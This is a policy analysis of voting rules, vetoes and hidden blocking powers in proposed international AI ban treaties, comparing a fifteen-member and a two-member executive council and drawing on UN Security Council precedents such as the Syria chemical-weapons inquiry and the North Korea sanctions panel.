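# Veto powers and voting rules in proposed international AI ban authorities

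## What an AI ban authority would decide, and what a veto does

An AI ban authority is a proposed international body that would enforce a treaty against developing AI beyond an agreed limit. The limit would be well below superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such authority exists, but several groups have published designs for one. The hardest case for any of these designs is when the member accused of breaking the treaty has the power to stop the vote.

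The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles written for a coalition led by the United States and China, though its drafters concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a larger agency open to all states. Its drafters warn that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

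Other proposals are less detailed or have a different aim. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development above a set scale. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines *A Narrow Path*, a plan that begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also contains a plain-English treaty, but for a joint project to build advanced AI. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports on American and British bills for a ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements but leaves their form open.

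### What the ban would cover

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system has that ability, and Scher and colleagues add that nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. The two MIRI-style drafts therefore regulate the inputs used to build AI. They treat anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

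A training threshold limits the number of computing operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. For models that existed before the treaty, they ban further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a government hiding a large training run would have to hide a lot of hardware. The concentrated supply chain also makes inspection easier. MIRI's *Summary* points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

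Research is the most contentious ingredient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. The drafts restrict research on more efficient training to halt this trend, but Scher and colleagues allow that some progress may be impossible to stop. If progress continued and nobody could lower the threshold, the ban would weaken every year.

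The book's draft copies the three organs of the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. All members meet in a conference. A small executive council takes the main decisions, and a technical secretariat, led by a director-general, monitors and reports. The nuclear test-ban treaty has the same three organs, with a council of 51 members according to the Federation of American Scientists. The MIRI draft drops the conference and leaves nearly everything to the council, so the council's voting rule matters most.

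### The decisions, in the order an accusation meets them

Suppose one member's intelligence service picks up signs that another member is training a large model in an undeclared data center. Handling the accusation would require up to five decisions.

1. Changing a threshold. If the suspicious run stays just under a limit that has become too generous, there is no violation until someone lowers the number. In both drafts the director-general can do this at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.
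2. Ordering an inspection. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request. Without one, the case rests on intelligence that the accused can dismiss as fabricated and that the accuser may not want to show.
3. Finding non-compliance. This is the formal decision that a member has broken the treaty. It can turn on technical judgments, such as whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one.
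4. Imposing penalties. The council might demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI* also allows it to take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, where other voting rules apply.
5. Endorsing force. The drafts speak of "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to strikes on data centers. In the MIRI draft a state may act first, and the council reviews afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate. By then it is the attacker whose conduct is up for judgment.

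These decisions depend on one another. Removing the veto over sanctions achieves little if a government can still block inspections, because without an inspection the case against it will never be strong enough to bring sanctions to a vote.

Two other decisions, on exemptions and amendments, are outside this path but can change its outcome. An exemption permits training that the ban would otherwise forbid, such as training for medical technology or self-driving cars, and an accused government could ask for one to make its project legal. An amendment changes the treaty itself, including the voting rules, so a member that can block amendments can keep any veto it already has.

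### Voting rules in a council of five

A hypothetical council has five members, A to E, with one vote each. E votes against a motion to find E in breach of the treaty. The count is four to one if the other members all vote in favor, or three to two if D sides with E.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Fewest members who can block | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 votes | 3 | Passes | Passes |
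| Two-thirds supermajority | 4 votes | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| Consensus | No objection | 1 (any member) | Fails | Fails |
| Simple majority, with vetoes for A and E | 3 votes, and no vote against from A or E | 1 (A or E), otherwise 3 | Fails | Fails |

A simple majority is more than half. A supermajority is any higher fraction the treaty sets in advance. With five members, a two-thirds supermajority takes four votes, because two-thirds of five is three and a third, which rounds up. Consensus means a decision stands if no member objects, which is slightly easier to reach than unanimity, where every member has to vote yes. A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that all the others support. Every member has this power under consensus, but a veto clause gives it only to named members. If the treaty had given the vetoes to A and B, the motion against E would have passed on both counts.

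The third column shows the blocking share, the smallest share of votes that can prevent a decision from reaching its required majority. If a council has n votes and a decision needs k of them, opponents need n − k + 1 to block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, gives the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few. If a decision needs four of five votes, for example, one opponent cannot block it because the other four can still pass it.

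Detailed rules can change these numbers. If only members "present and voting" count, a motion can pass by two votes to one when two members abstain. If two-thirds of the council must also attend, D and E can stop a simple-majority vote by staying away, even though voting against the motion would not be enough to defeat it. A member has a hidden veto when a clause other than the voting rule lets it block action in this way.

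The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when no decision is made. Usually nothing changes, so a veto favors whoever is already doing the disputed activity. A treaty can reverse this by prohibiting the activity unless it is approved. Under the MIRI draft, a supervised training run may start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side can block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hardware version, in which chips lock down unless the major states keep renewing their software. The study suggests that such a veto could be seen as desirable, since AI development could then proceed only with the consent of all the major parties.

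### Blocking new rules and blocking enforcement

A treaty can let a member refuse new rules without letting it block its own punishment for breaking a rule it has signed. The classic statement of this distinction is from June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, in a passage that the Australian diplomatic document *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* reproduces. Baruch was objecting to the power to block punishment, and he said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

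There is a decent case for letting major states veto new rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that without a veto, the other states could collude against one of them, for example by writing a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that country or forces a leading developer to share its technology. The drawback is that the most risk-tolerant member then sets the limits for everyone. The paper adds that governments might still let a supermajority overrule any member if they are unsure enough about who will be outvoted.

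None of this applies easily to enforcement, since the accused government has already consented to the rule. The remaining reason to want a veto is distrust of the judges. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the Soviet Union abstained on Baruch's plan because it was unwilling to give up its veto. A study reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, attributes the refusal to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American nuclear dominance. A government can want a veto over enforcement because it expects a rival to run it, whether or not it plans to cheat.

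The two uses are harder to tell apart for AI than they were for Baruch. Lowering a threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP looks like a new obligation, and a member could reasonably claim the right to refuse it. But if algorithms have improved tenfold since the ban was signed, the lower number only restores the original ban. Members could agree on a range in advance, so that each has already consented to any threshold within it and moving the threshold inside the range adds no new obligation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a similar rule for chip software, with a supermajority required for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within specified values.

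When the authority votes on exemptions, a veto keeps the ban strict because it blocks permission to train. Abolishing every veto would therefore also make exemptions easier to obtain.

### Why a shielded member is so dangerous here

Arms-control treaties can survive some cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. In each case, other states already had nuclear weapons and could deter the new nuclear state from using its own.

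A country that cheated on an AI ban would be in a very different position, because the others would have stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Leads in AI are short because rivals keep working. If a ban binds every member except one, the exempt member's lead grows for as long as the others comply, and it could become the only country with superintelligence. Other governments can foresee this, so a veto over enforcement may ruin the treaty before anyone cheats, by making it unwise to stop first.

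A veto could do even more harm if the controls are built into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that has bypassed the limits on its own chips and then refuses to sign software updates for everyone else's, so that its rivals' chips shut down while its own keep running.

People disagree about how much the sole holder would gain. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted might give them unrivalled economic and military power, and that one that didn't could kill everyone, including its owners. The monopoly will seem less frightening to readers who expect AI to change the balance of power slowly. But some people who aren't campaigning for a ban also worry about it. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that in September 2026 the heads of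 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Council to make sure that the power of AI does not end up in one company or country.

Even if a member has a veto in the council, other states could still use their own sanctions, intelligence services and armed forces against it without a vote. These may be enough against a small country, but using them on a nuclear power would risk the kind of military conflict that MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avert.

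## Who could block action under the published draft treaties

Suppose Chinese intelligence finds an undeclared data center in the United States and suspects that a company is using it to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The American government denies it. Under both detailed drafts, the training run would be illegal and the United States would be responsible for it, because each member promises to prevent such training by anyone in its territory. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* would have a council of fifteen governments judge the case, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave it to a council of two, the United States and China.

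The early steps are the same. China notifies the United States, the director-general and the executive council of its concern, and the United States has five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, China can request a challenge inspection. Any member can make a complaint, even one without a seat on the council, and nobody can block it.

### A council of fifteen

The book's draft reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The conference of all members elects the other ten for two-year terms, with the seats spread across the world's regions. The notes in If Anyone Builds It justify the reserved seats on the grounds that the same five countries were the original nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would probably have failed without them. Each of the fifteen members,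 including these five, has one vote and no veto.

An inspection needs the approval of "a majority of the Executive Council", which is eight of its fifteen members. The United States can vote on its own case and will presumably vote no, so China needs eight votes from the other fourteen members, including its own. To defeat the request, the United States needs seven other members to vote no or abstain. Both have the same effect because approval requires eight votes in favor.

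Members can block the inspection more easily by staying away than by abstaining. The council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members, which is ten, so it can't act if six are absent. The United States could therefore stop the inspection by boycotting the meeting with five partners, instead of the seven it would need if they abstained. If Britain and France joined the boycott, the United States would need only three of the ten elected members. The five permanent members couldn't block the inspection by themselves with a boycott, because the ten elected members would still make a quorum, and eight of them could order it.

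A boycott has drawbacks for those who join it, because it stops all the council's other business, including any exemptions they want, and everyone can see who is responsible. But a few weeks without a quorum might be enough to finish a run that only just breaks the limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days, and 10,000 can do it in just over one day. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about four months, so the boycott would have to last much longer to protect it.

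If the inspection goes ahead and finds evidence, the council votes on whether the United States broke the treaty. The draft is less exact about this vote, because Article III requires "a majority" for all decisions that have no special rule but doesn't specify a majority of what. Suppose twelve members attend and vote seven to five for a non-compliance finding. Seven is a majority of those present but not of the council, so the United States could argue that the motion had failed. The draft is clearer about changes to technical rules. Members try to reach consensus for 24 hours, and then a majority of those "present and voting" decides. A final treaty should be at least as clear about non-compliance findings, because the losing side would have a strong reason to dispute the count.

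The council can then impose penalties, again by majority. The United States couldn't block them alone, but it is less clear how much losing the vote would hurt it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which considers how such agreements might end, assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If that is right, the finding of a violation may matter more than the penalties, because it is the official statement that a government violated the treaty.

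The United States might instead ask for an exemption to make the run legal, but this would be harder than defeating the inspection. An exemption needs a two-thirds vote, or ten of fifteen, so six opponents could refuse one. The director-general must also consider the activity safe. The draft therefore makes the ban easier to enforce, which takes eight votes, than to relax.

Appointing or recalling the director-general also requires a two-thirds majority. A group of six could therefore keep a director-general in office against the wishes of the other nine, or leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate. An empty post would be a serious problem because only the director-general can tighten a threshold without waiting for the council.

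The authority can act more quickly on declared training runs by ordering them to pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. The draft gives this power to the authority as a whole and doesn't specify whether the council or the technical secretariat would use it. The secretariat would decide faster, but the United States couldn't block the order with its vote alone in either case.

### A council of two

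Under Scher and colleagues' draft, requests for an inspection go to an Executive Council on which both the accusing and the accused country sit. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members," according to Article III, and Article X repeats the rule for challenge inspections. The United States could therefore block an inspection that China supported.

China might still ask the council for a finding, based on satellite images or intercepted messages. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but the word probably separates the council's own decisions from its vetoes of decisions by the technical secretariat, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, supports this reading because it describes the council as acting by "unanimous consensus". A lawyer could argue instead that ruling on a complaint is reactive and so doesn't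 need consensus. Under the more likely reading, the United States could block the finding and every penalty that depends on it. The same rule would help China if it attacked the data center on its own initiative, because the council couldn't condemn the attack without China's agreement.

The draft also envisages chips that the council could switch off remotely when it can't verify compliance. Because this would be a council decision, it would need the consent of the government whose chips they were, so that government could block the shutdown.

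Each council member can also veto the technical secretariat's decisions, including its choice of methods for monitoring declared data centers, such as cameras, power measurements or resident inspectors. A veto can therefore affect a case long before anyone makes an accusation. The United States, for example, could veto a method because it did not want it used at one of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, and they would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. That would make it easier for a government to hide a training run there.

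China would still have some ways to build a case. The draft forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and the secretariat must give the United States and China all the information it has about compliance. Whistleblowers can report to the secretariat in confidence, and other members must offer them asylum. But the secretariat's duty to protect a whistleblower's identity can conflict with its duty not to "filter or withhold information" from either power. An American engineer thinking of reporting the hidden data center would want to know which duty takes priority.

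### Whether the United States could veto a pause in its own training run

Suppose an American company has declared a legal training run that uses less than 10^24 FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors have approved it. Halfway through, the model shows unexpected abilities. Article IV allows the technical secretariat to order a pause until it considers the run safe. But Article III gives each council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB" and makes no exception for pauses, so on a plain reading the United States could cancel the order.

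Scher and colleagues' notes support the plain reading, that any Executive Council member can veto a pause. They count the secretariat's ability to decide quickly as an advantage, but add that its decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The draft's wording gives some support to the opposite reading. The clause on exemptions mentions the veto and the clause on pauses doesn't, so perhaps the drafters meant that a pause couldn't be vetoed. Another line of Article III describes the veto as a power over the secretariat's "recommendations", a word that hardly fits an order to stop. The draft also sets no deadline for using the veto and has no rule on whether a company must obey the order in the meantime.

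This veto would make little difference to the secret run in the original case. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal whether or not anyone orders a pause. A government that discovers such a run must also halt it, and can't let it resume without the secretariat's approval, which China could veto.

The veto would matter much more for an approved training run. The draft has no procedure for the Chinese inspectors to withdraw their approval once training has begun. A pause order may be the only legal way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, and the country with the most to gain from continuing could cancel the order.

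One possible fix is to add a sentence barring members from vetoing a pause in their own territory. The United States could reasonably object that, because a pause has no time limit, a biased secretariat could hold up legitimate American work indefinitely. A right of appeal might answer this objection, but with the present council any appeal would go to the same two governments.

### Hidden vetoes over inspections

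Both drafts require the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the members of the inspection team. Under the book's draft, the United States could therefore lose the vote on an inspection and still block it alone by rejecting every proposed member. Blocking it would otherwise take seven other governments. If the council orders an inspection based on the secretariat's own analysis, there is no requesting country, so only the inspected country has to approve the team.

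Governments have good reasons to want some say over which inspectors come. Inspectors might see trade secrets or military systems, and some might be spies. Both drafts require the authority to keep lists of approved inspectors. This could make the clause fairly harmless, because a government that had already approved two hundred people would find it awkward to object to all of them in a crisis.

The drafts don't require a minimum number of approved inspectors or stop a member from withdrawing its approval once it knows an inspection is coming. They also don't provide for a case in which no inspector is acceptable. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection, but it has no deadline for accepting the team.

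The drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The limit protects members from harassment, and 20 inspections may be plenty for large data centers, which are easy to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A government that spread an illegal project over many small sites, or set up decoys, could cause inspectors to use up their 20 visits. A majority of the council can raise the limit in the book's draft, but the draft with two members requires consensus, so the United States could block a twenty-first inspection on its territory by refusing to raise the limit.

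A government can also refuse entry, which would break the treaty. A council of fifteen could treat the refusal as a violation in itself, but a council of two could do so only with the consent of the government that refused.

Neither draft bars a member from voting on its own conduct. In the book's draft, this makes no difference when all fifteen members attend. A motion against the United States needs eight votes from the other fourteen whether the United States votes against it or doesn't vote, because eight is a majority of both fifteen and fourteen. In a council of two, however, the United States could block the motion with its own vote. Barring it from voting wouldn't be enough, because China would then be both the accuser and the only judge.

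Members would find it hard to correct these rules once either treaty was in force. Under the book's draft, an amendment fails if any party rejects it, and changes to the voting procedures count as amendments. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only the United States and China can block an amendment. Other members can recommend one, but the council doesn't have to adopt it.

### When China or another country is the accused

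If the suspicious data center is in China, the same rules apply. In the council of fifteen, China has one vote, so to block action it would need seven other members to withhold their support or five to join a boycott. If Russia joined the boycott, China would need four elected members as well. In the council of two, China could block the inspection, the finding and the penalties by itself.

In practice, a Chinese veto over inspections might hinder other governments more than an American one. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records are one of the main ways to find hidden chips, but they are of little use for smuggled chips, so other governments would depend more on inspections to check China's declarations. A secret American project would be more likely to have bought its chips from suppliers with checkable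 records.

If the accused is a country without a seat, such as India, the two-member council can invite it to join the debate but not to vote. India may not need a vote, because either member can refuse the inspection, and an ally on the council could do that for it. The veto therefore protects the members' allies and clients as well as the members themselves. If neither member had an interest in the outcome, the council might well be the "neutral arbitrator" that MIRI's *Summary* suggests it could be, but it can't play that role when one of its members is the accused.

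### Why Scher and colleagues chose two members

The notes to the book's draft already mention a narrower arrangement between the United States and China, for governments that don't trust an international organization to stay independent of its most powerful members. Scher and colleagues developed that idea, mainly because the two countries lead the world in AI and no agreement would work without both. They add that rules are easier to update when fewer governments have to consent, and that the arrangement takes as little autonomy as possible from either side. They also didn't want to decide in advance who else deserves a seat, so they leave that to negotiation.

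The council could grow, although MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two governments. Each new member would receive the same veto, making deadlock more likely. If the council admitted Britain, France and Russia, five governments could stop an inspection. A drafter who wanted to satisfy more great powers by giving them seats would also have to change the voting rule.

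Scher and colleagues also defend consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. This is a good argument for requiring consensus on exemptions and higher thresholds, but not on non-compliance findings. It also depends on the agreement having no end date, as in their draft. Finke considers a fixed term, after which members would vote on an extension. If that vote required consensus, one government could end the ban by blocking the extension.

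A better defense is that the draft doesn't rely much on the council for enforcement. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, with full access to the secretariat's information, and could act on their own conclusions. The American and Soviet missile treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents similarly left verification to the two sides. A deadlocked council would therefore be less damaging, because China could still reach its own conclusion about the data center, though without seeing inside it. But other countries would have no official finding to help them decide whether to join in sanctions, and if Finke is right about reputation, the United States would have escaped the consequence it had most reason to fear.

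The notes also describe the council as one that "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That precedent doesn't fit, because no member of the IAEA board has a veto. A nearly identical sentence makes more sense in the notes to the book's draft, where the council of fifteen follows the IAEA's voting procedures. Perhaps the drafters left the sentence in when they replaced that council with a smaller one.

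### Other proposals

An older text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on AI systems above the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. The treaty has no executive council or voting rule of its own. Its members would report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where an accused government with a veto there could block action. They would also negotiate in good faith about creating an agency to verify compliance and adjust the thresholds.

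Under this treaty, China could take its suspicions about the American data center to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Inspections would have to wait for a separate protocol on independent evaluators, which the United States could delay by not agreeing to the terms. The two governments would settle their dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, so the United States would have to agree to the method. A conference in Geneva would review the thresholds at least once a year, but Miotti's draft has no voting rule for it. Leaving the agency for later probably makes such a treaty easier to sign, but the members would then negotiate the voting rules when some of them might already have projects to protect.

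Other proposals would give the decision to a different kind of body. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and of developers' information security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Technical experts might be more willing than diplomats to judge a case on its merits, but the institutes would still belong to governments. A treaty based on this proposal would have to specify whether the American institute could vote on an American project, and whether the others could overrule it. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, also proposes new institutions, which *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* presents as a condition for stable implementation around the world. Each of these institutions would need rules on the same questions.

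Another draft treaty may follow. Slides from May 2026 by The Millennium Project (2026), a think tank that studies the future, list a draft UN treaty on AI as a subject for discussion. José Villalobos is leading the work on it at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The slides also mention a draft resolution for a committee to study whether a UN agency for AI is feasible.

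### Who can block each decision

The table compares the two detailed drafts. For the fifteen-member council, it assumes that all members vote and that a majority means eight. Six members could also block any vote in that council by staying away, which would deny it a quorum.

| Decision | Who can block it in the council of fifteen | Who can block it in the council of two |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an emergency change to a threshold | Eight members | The United States or China |
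| Ordering a challenge inspection | Eight members | The United States or China |
| Approving the inspectors | The inspected country or the country that made the request | The inspected country or the country that made the request |
| Allowing more than 20 inspections a year in one country | Eight members | The United States or China |
| Making a non-compliance finding | Eight members | The United States or China |
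| Imposing penalties | Eight members | The United States or China |
| Pausing a declared training run | No single member | The United States or China, on a plain reading |
| Granting an exemption | Six members, or the director-general | The United States, China or the director-general |
| Condemning a member's use of force | Eight members | The United States or China |
| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Six members | The United States or China |
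| Amending the treaty | Any party to the treaty | The United States or China |

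## The UN Security Council model: five members who can stop enforcement

Miotti's treaty would send suspected violations directly to the UN Security Council, while the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* would let the authority make its own finding and then ask the Council to act. The Council is attractive because its decisions bind every UN member, including governments that never signed an AI treaty, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

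### How Article 27 works

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each of the Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions, such as adopting an agenda, need nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase gives the permanent members their veto, although Article 27 doesn't use the word.

Read literally, the phrase requires all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council soon dropped that reading. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015) traces the change to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and it passed anyway. The Soviet representative didn't want this to set a precedent, but it did. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can now let it pass by abstaining, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains. In 2020, one resolution passed with one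 permanent member in favor and the other four abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates a handbook on the Council.

Members can also block a resolution without a veto. A resolution needs nine votes to pass, so any seven members can defeat it by voting no or abstaining. Blocking an inspection in the book's proposed AI council would take eight members, so the Security Council would be slightly easier to block even if nobody had a veto.

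Any one of the five can also block changes to the veto itself. Under Article 108, amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, concludes that the veto will probably remain for the foreseeable future.

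### The duty to abstain, and where it stops

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. The rule applies to permanent and elected members alike. It is meant to prevent any member from being "party, judge and jury at the same time", a phrase quoted in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014).

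The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting doesn't apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. The great powers insisted on this in 1945, arguing that they could not be expected to act on so serious a matter because of a decision they had not agreed to. The Council can therefore make recommendations about a great power's dispute without that power's vote, but that power can veto any attempt to coerce it.

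Even under Chapter VI, members soon stopped observing the rule. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and cites a scholar who found sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina did not take part in a 1960 vote on the removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory to Israel.

In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft also urged a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", which placed it within Chapter VI. Yet Sievers and Daws (2017) point out in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to keep anyone from questioning their own votes later.

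The rule is also easy to evade. It is not always clear who counts as a "party to a dispute", a government can argue that a matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, and negotiators sometimes leave unclear which chapter a resolution falls under. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that the duty to abstain still binds members despite decades of neglect. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). A definition from the Assembly would put pressure on the permanent members but wouldn't bind the Council. For now, the accused member in effect decides whether the duty applies to it. An AI treaty that copied the clause without naming someone else to decide when it applies would have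 the same problem.

### Shielding oneself, an ally and the evidence

On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun the day before. The United States and Albania had originally drafted the resolution under Chapter VII to condemn the aggression. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes how they removed the Chapter VII wording and changed "condemns" to "deplores" shortly before the vote, apparently to meet Chinese concerns. Eleven members voted in favor, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Because the final text fell under Chapter VI, there was a good case that Russia had a duty to abstain, as Norway argued afterwards. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on Ukraine* (2022) records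 a Ukrainian objection to this.

Other permanent members have done the same. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama. The United States has cast 94 vetoes in all, most often to protect Israel.

The Syrian case is closer to what an AI authority would face, because it concerned a technical investigation. In 2015 the Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, with Russian and American support, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Its mandate was due to end on 17 November 2017, and the Council first voted on renewing it on 24 October, two days before the inquiry was due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia asked to postpone the vote until members had read the report, but lost by eight votes to four. It then vetoed the renewal, which eleven members supported. UN Press's *Security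 Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* shows that Bolivia also wanted to see the report first, and that Ethiopia voted for renewal but thought Russia's concerns deserved attention.

The request was reasonable, but Russia's later conduct makes it hard to believe that this was its real motive. The report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia rejected the findings and vetoed another renewal on 16 November. A Russian-backed alternative won only four votes. The next day Japan proposed an extension of just 30 days, but Russia vetoed that too, and the inquiry ended that day. CGTN's *UN fails to adopt resolution on Syrian chemical weapons inquiry* gives the vote on Japan's proposal as twelve in favor and two against.

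In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN Panel of Experts that investigated violations of sanctions on North Korea. The Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years, but this time thirteen members voted in favor, Russia voted against and China abstained. UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the arguments. Before the vote, Russia called the panel a weapon that served the West and said it relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. After the vote, the American representative said that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations in the previous year. The Russian representative replied that Western states wanted to use the panel to spread "unfounded insinuations" against Russia. South Korea's representative said the veto was almost like "destroying a CCTV to avoid being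 caught red-handed".

| Vote | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the Syria inquiry for a year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew the Syria inquiry for a year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew the Syria inquiry for 30 days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |
| 25 February 2022 | Deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine | 11 | Russia | China, India, United Arab Emirates |
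| March 2024 | Renew the North Korea panel | 13 | Russia | China |

All five proposals received more than the nine votes they needed. China abstained each time, and under the literal reading of "concurring votes" its abstentions would also have blocked all five.

The sanctions on North Korea remained in force after the panel closed, as several Council members stressed, according to Security Council Report (2026). The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them would have taken a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. The panel's mandate did have an end date, so Russia could close it by refusing to renew it. The Syria inquiry ended in the same way. An AI authority's inspectors would be much safer with a permanent mandate than with one that needed a vote every year. (The nuclear deal with Iran turned this default around for sanctions, which is why a failed attempt to prolong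 sanctions relief led to their return in September 2025, as reported in UN News' *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025).)

Eleven governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, have since formed their own team to monitor the North Korean sanctions. The UN panel used to report twice a year. The new team had published two reports by August 2026, nearly two years after it began, and some Council members seem to think it has less authority than the panel did, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia can also dismiss it more easily because neither Russia nor China takes part.

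### What a threat does before the vote

By the end of 2025 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. These figures exclude proposals that were dropped or watered down because a veto seemed certain. Diplomats call these cases "pocket vetoes". They are hard to count because a written record exists only if a government circulates its draft as an official document, and governments mostly do that when they expect the draft to pass. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action.

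The Ukraine vote gives a rare view of this bargaining because both versions of the text are known. The sponsors gave up the Chapter VII wording and the word "condemns" even though they expected Russia to veto the resolution. They may have gained China's abstention in return.

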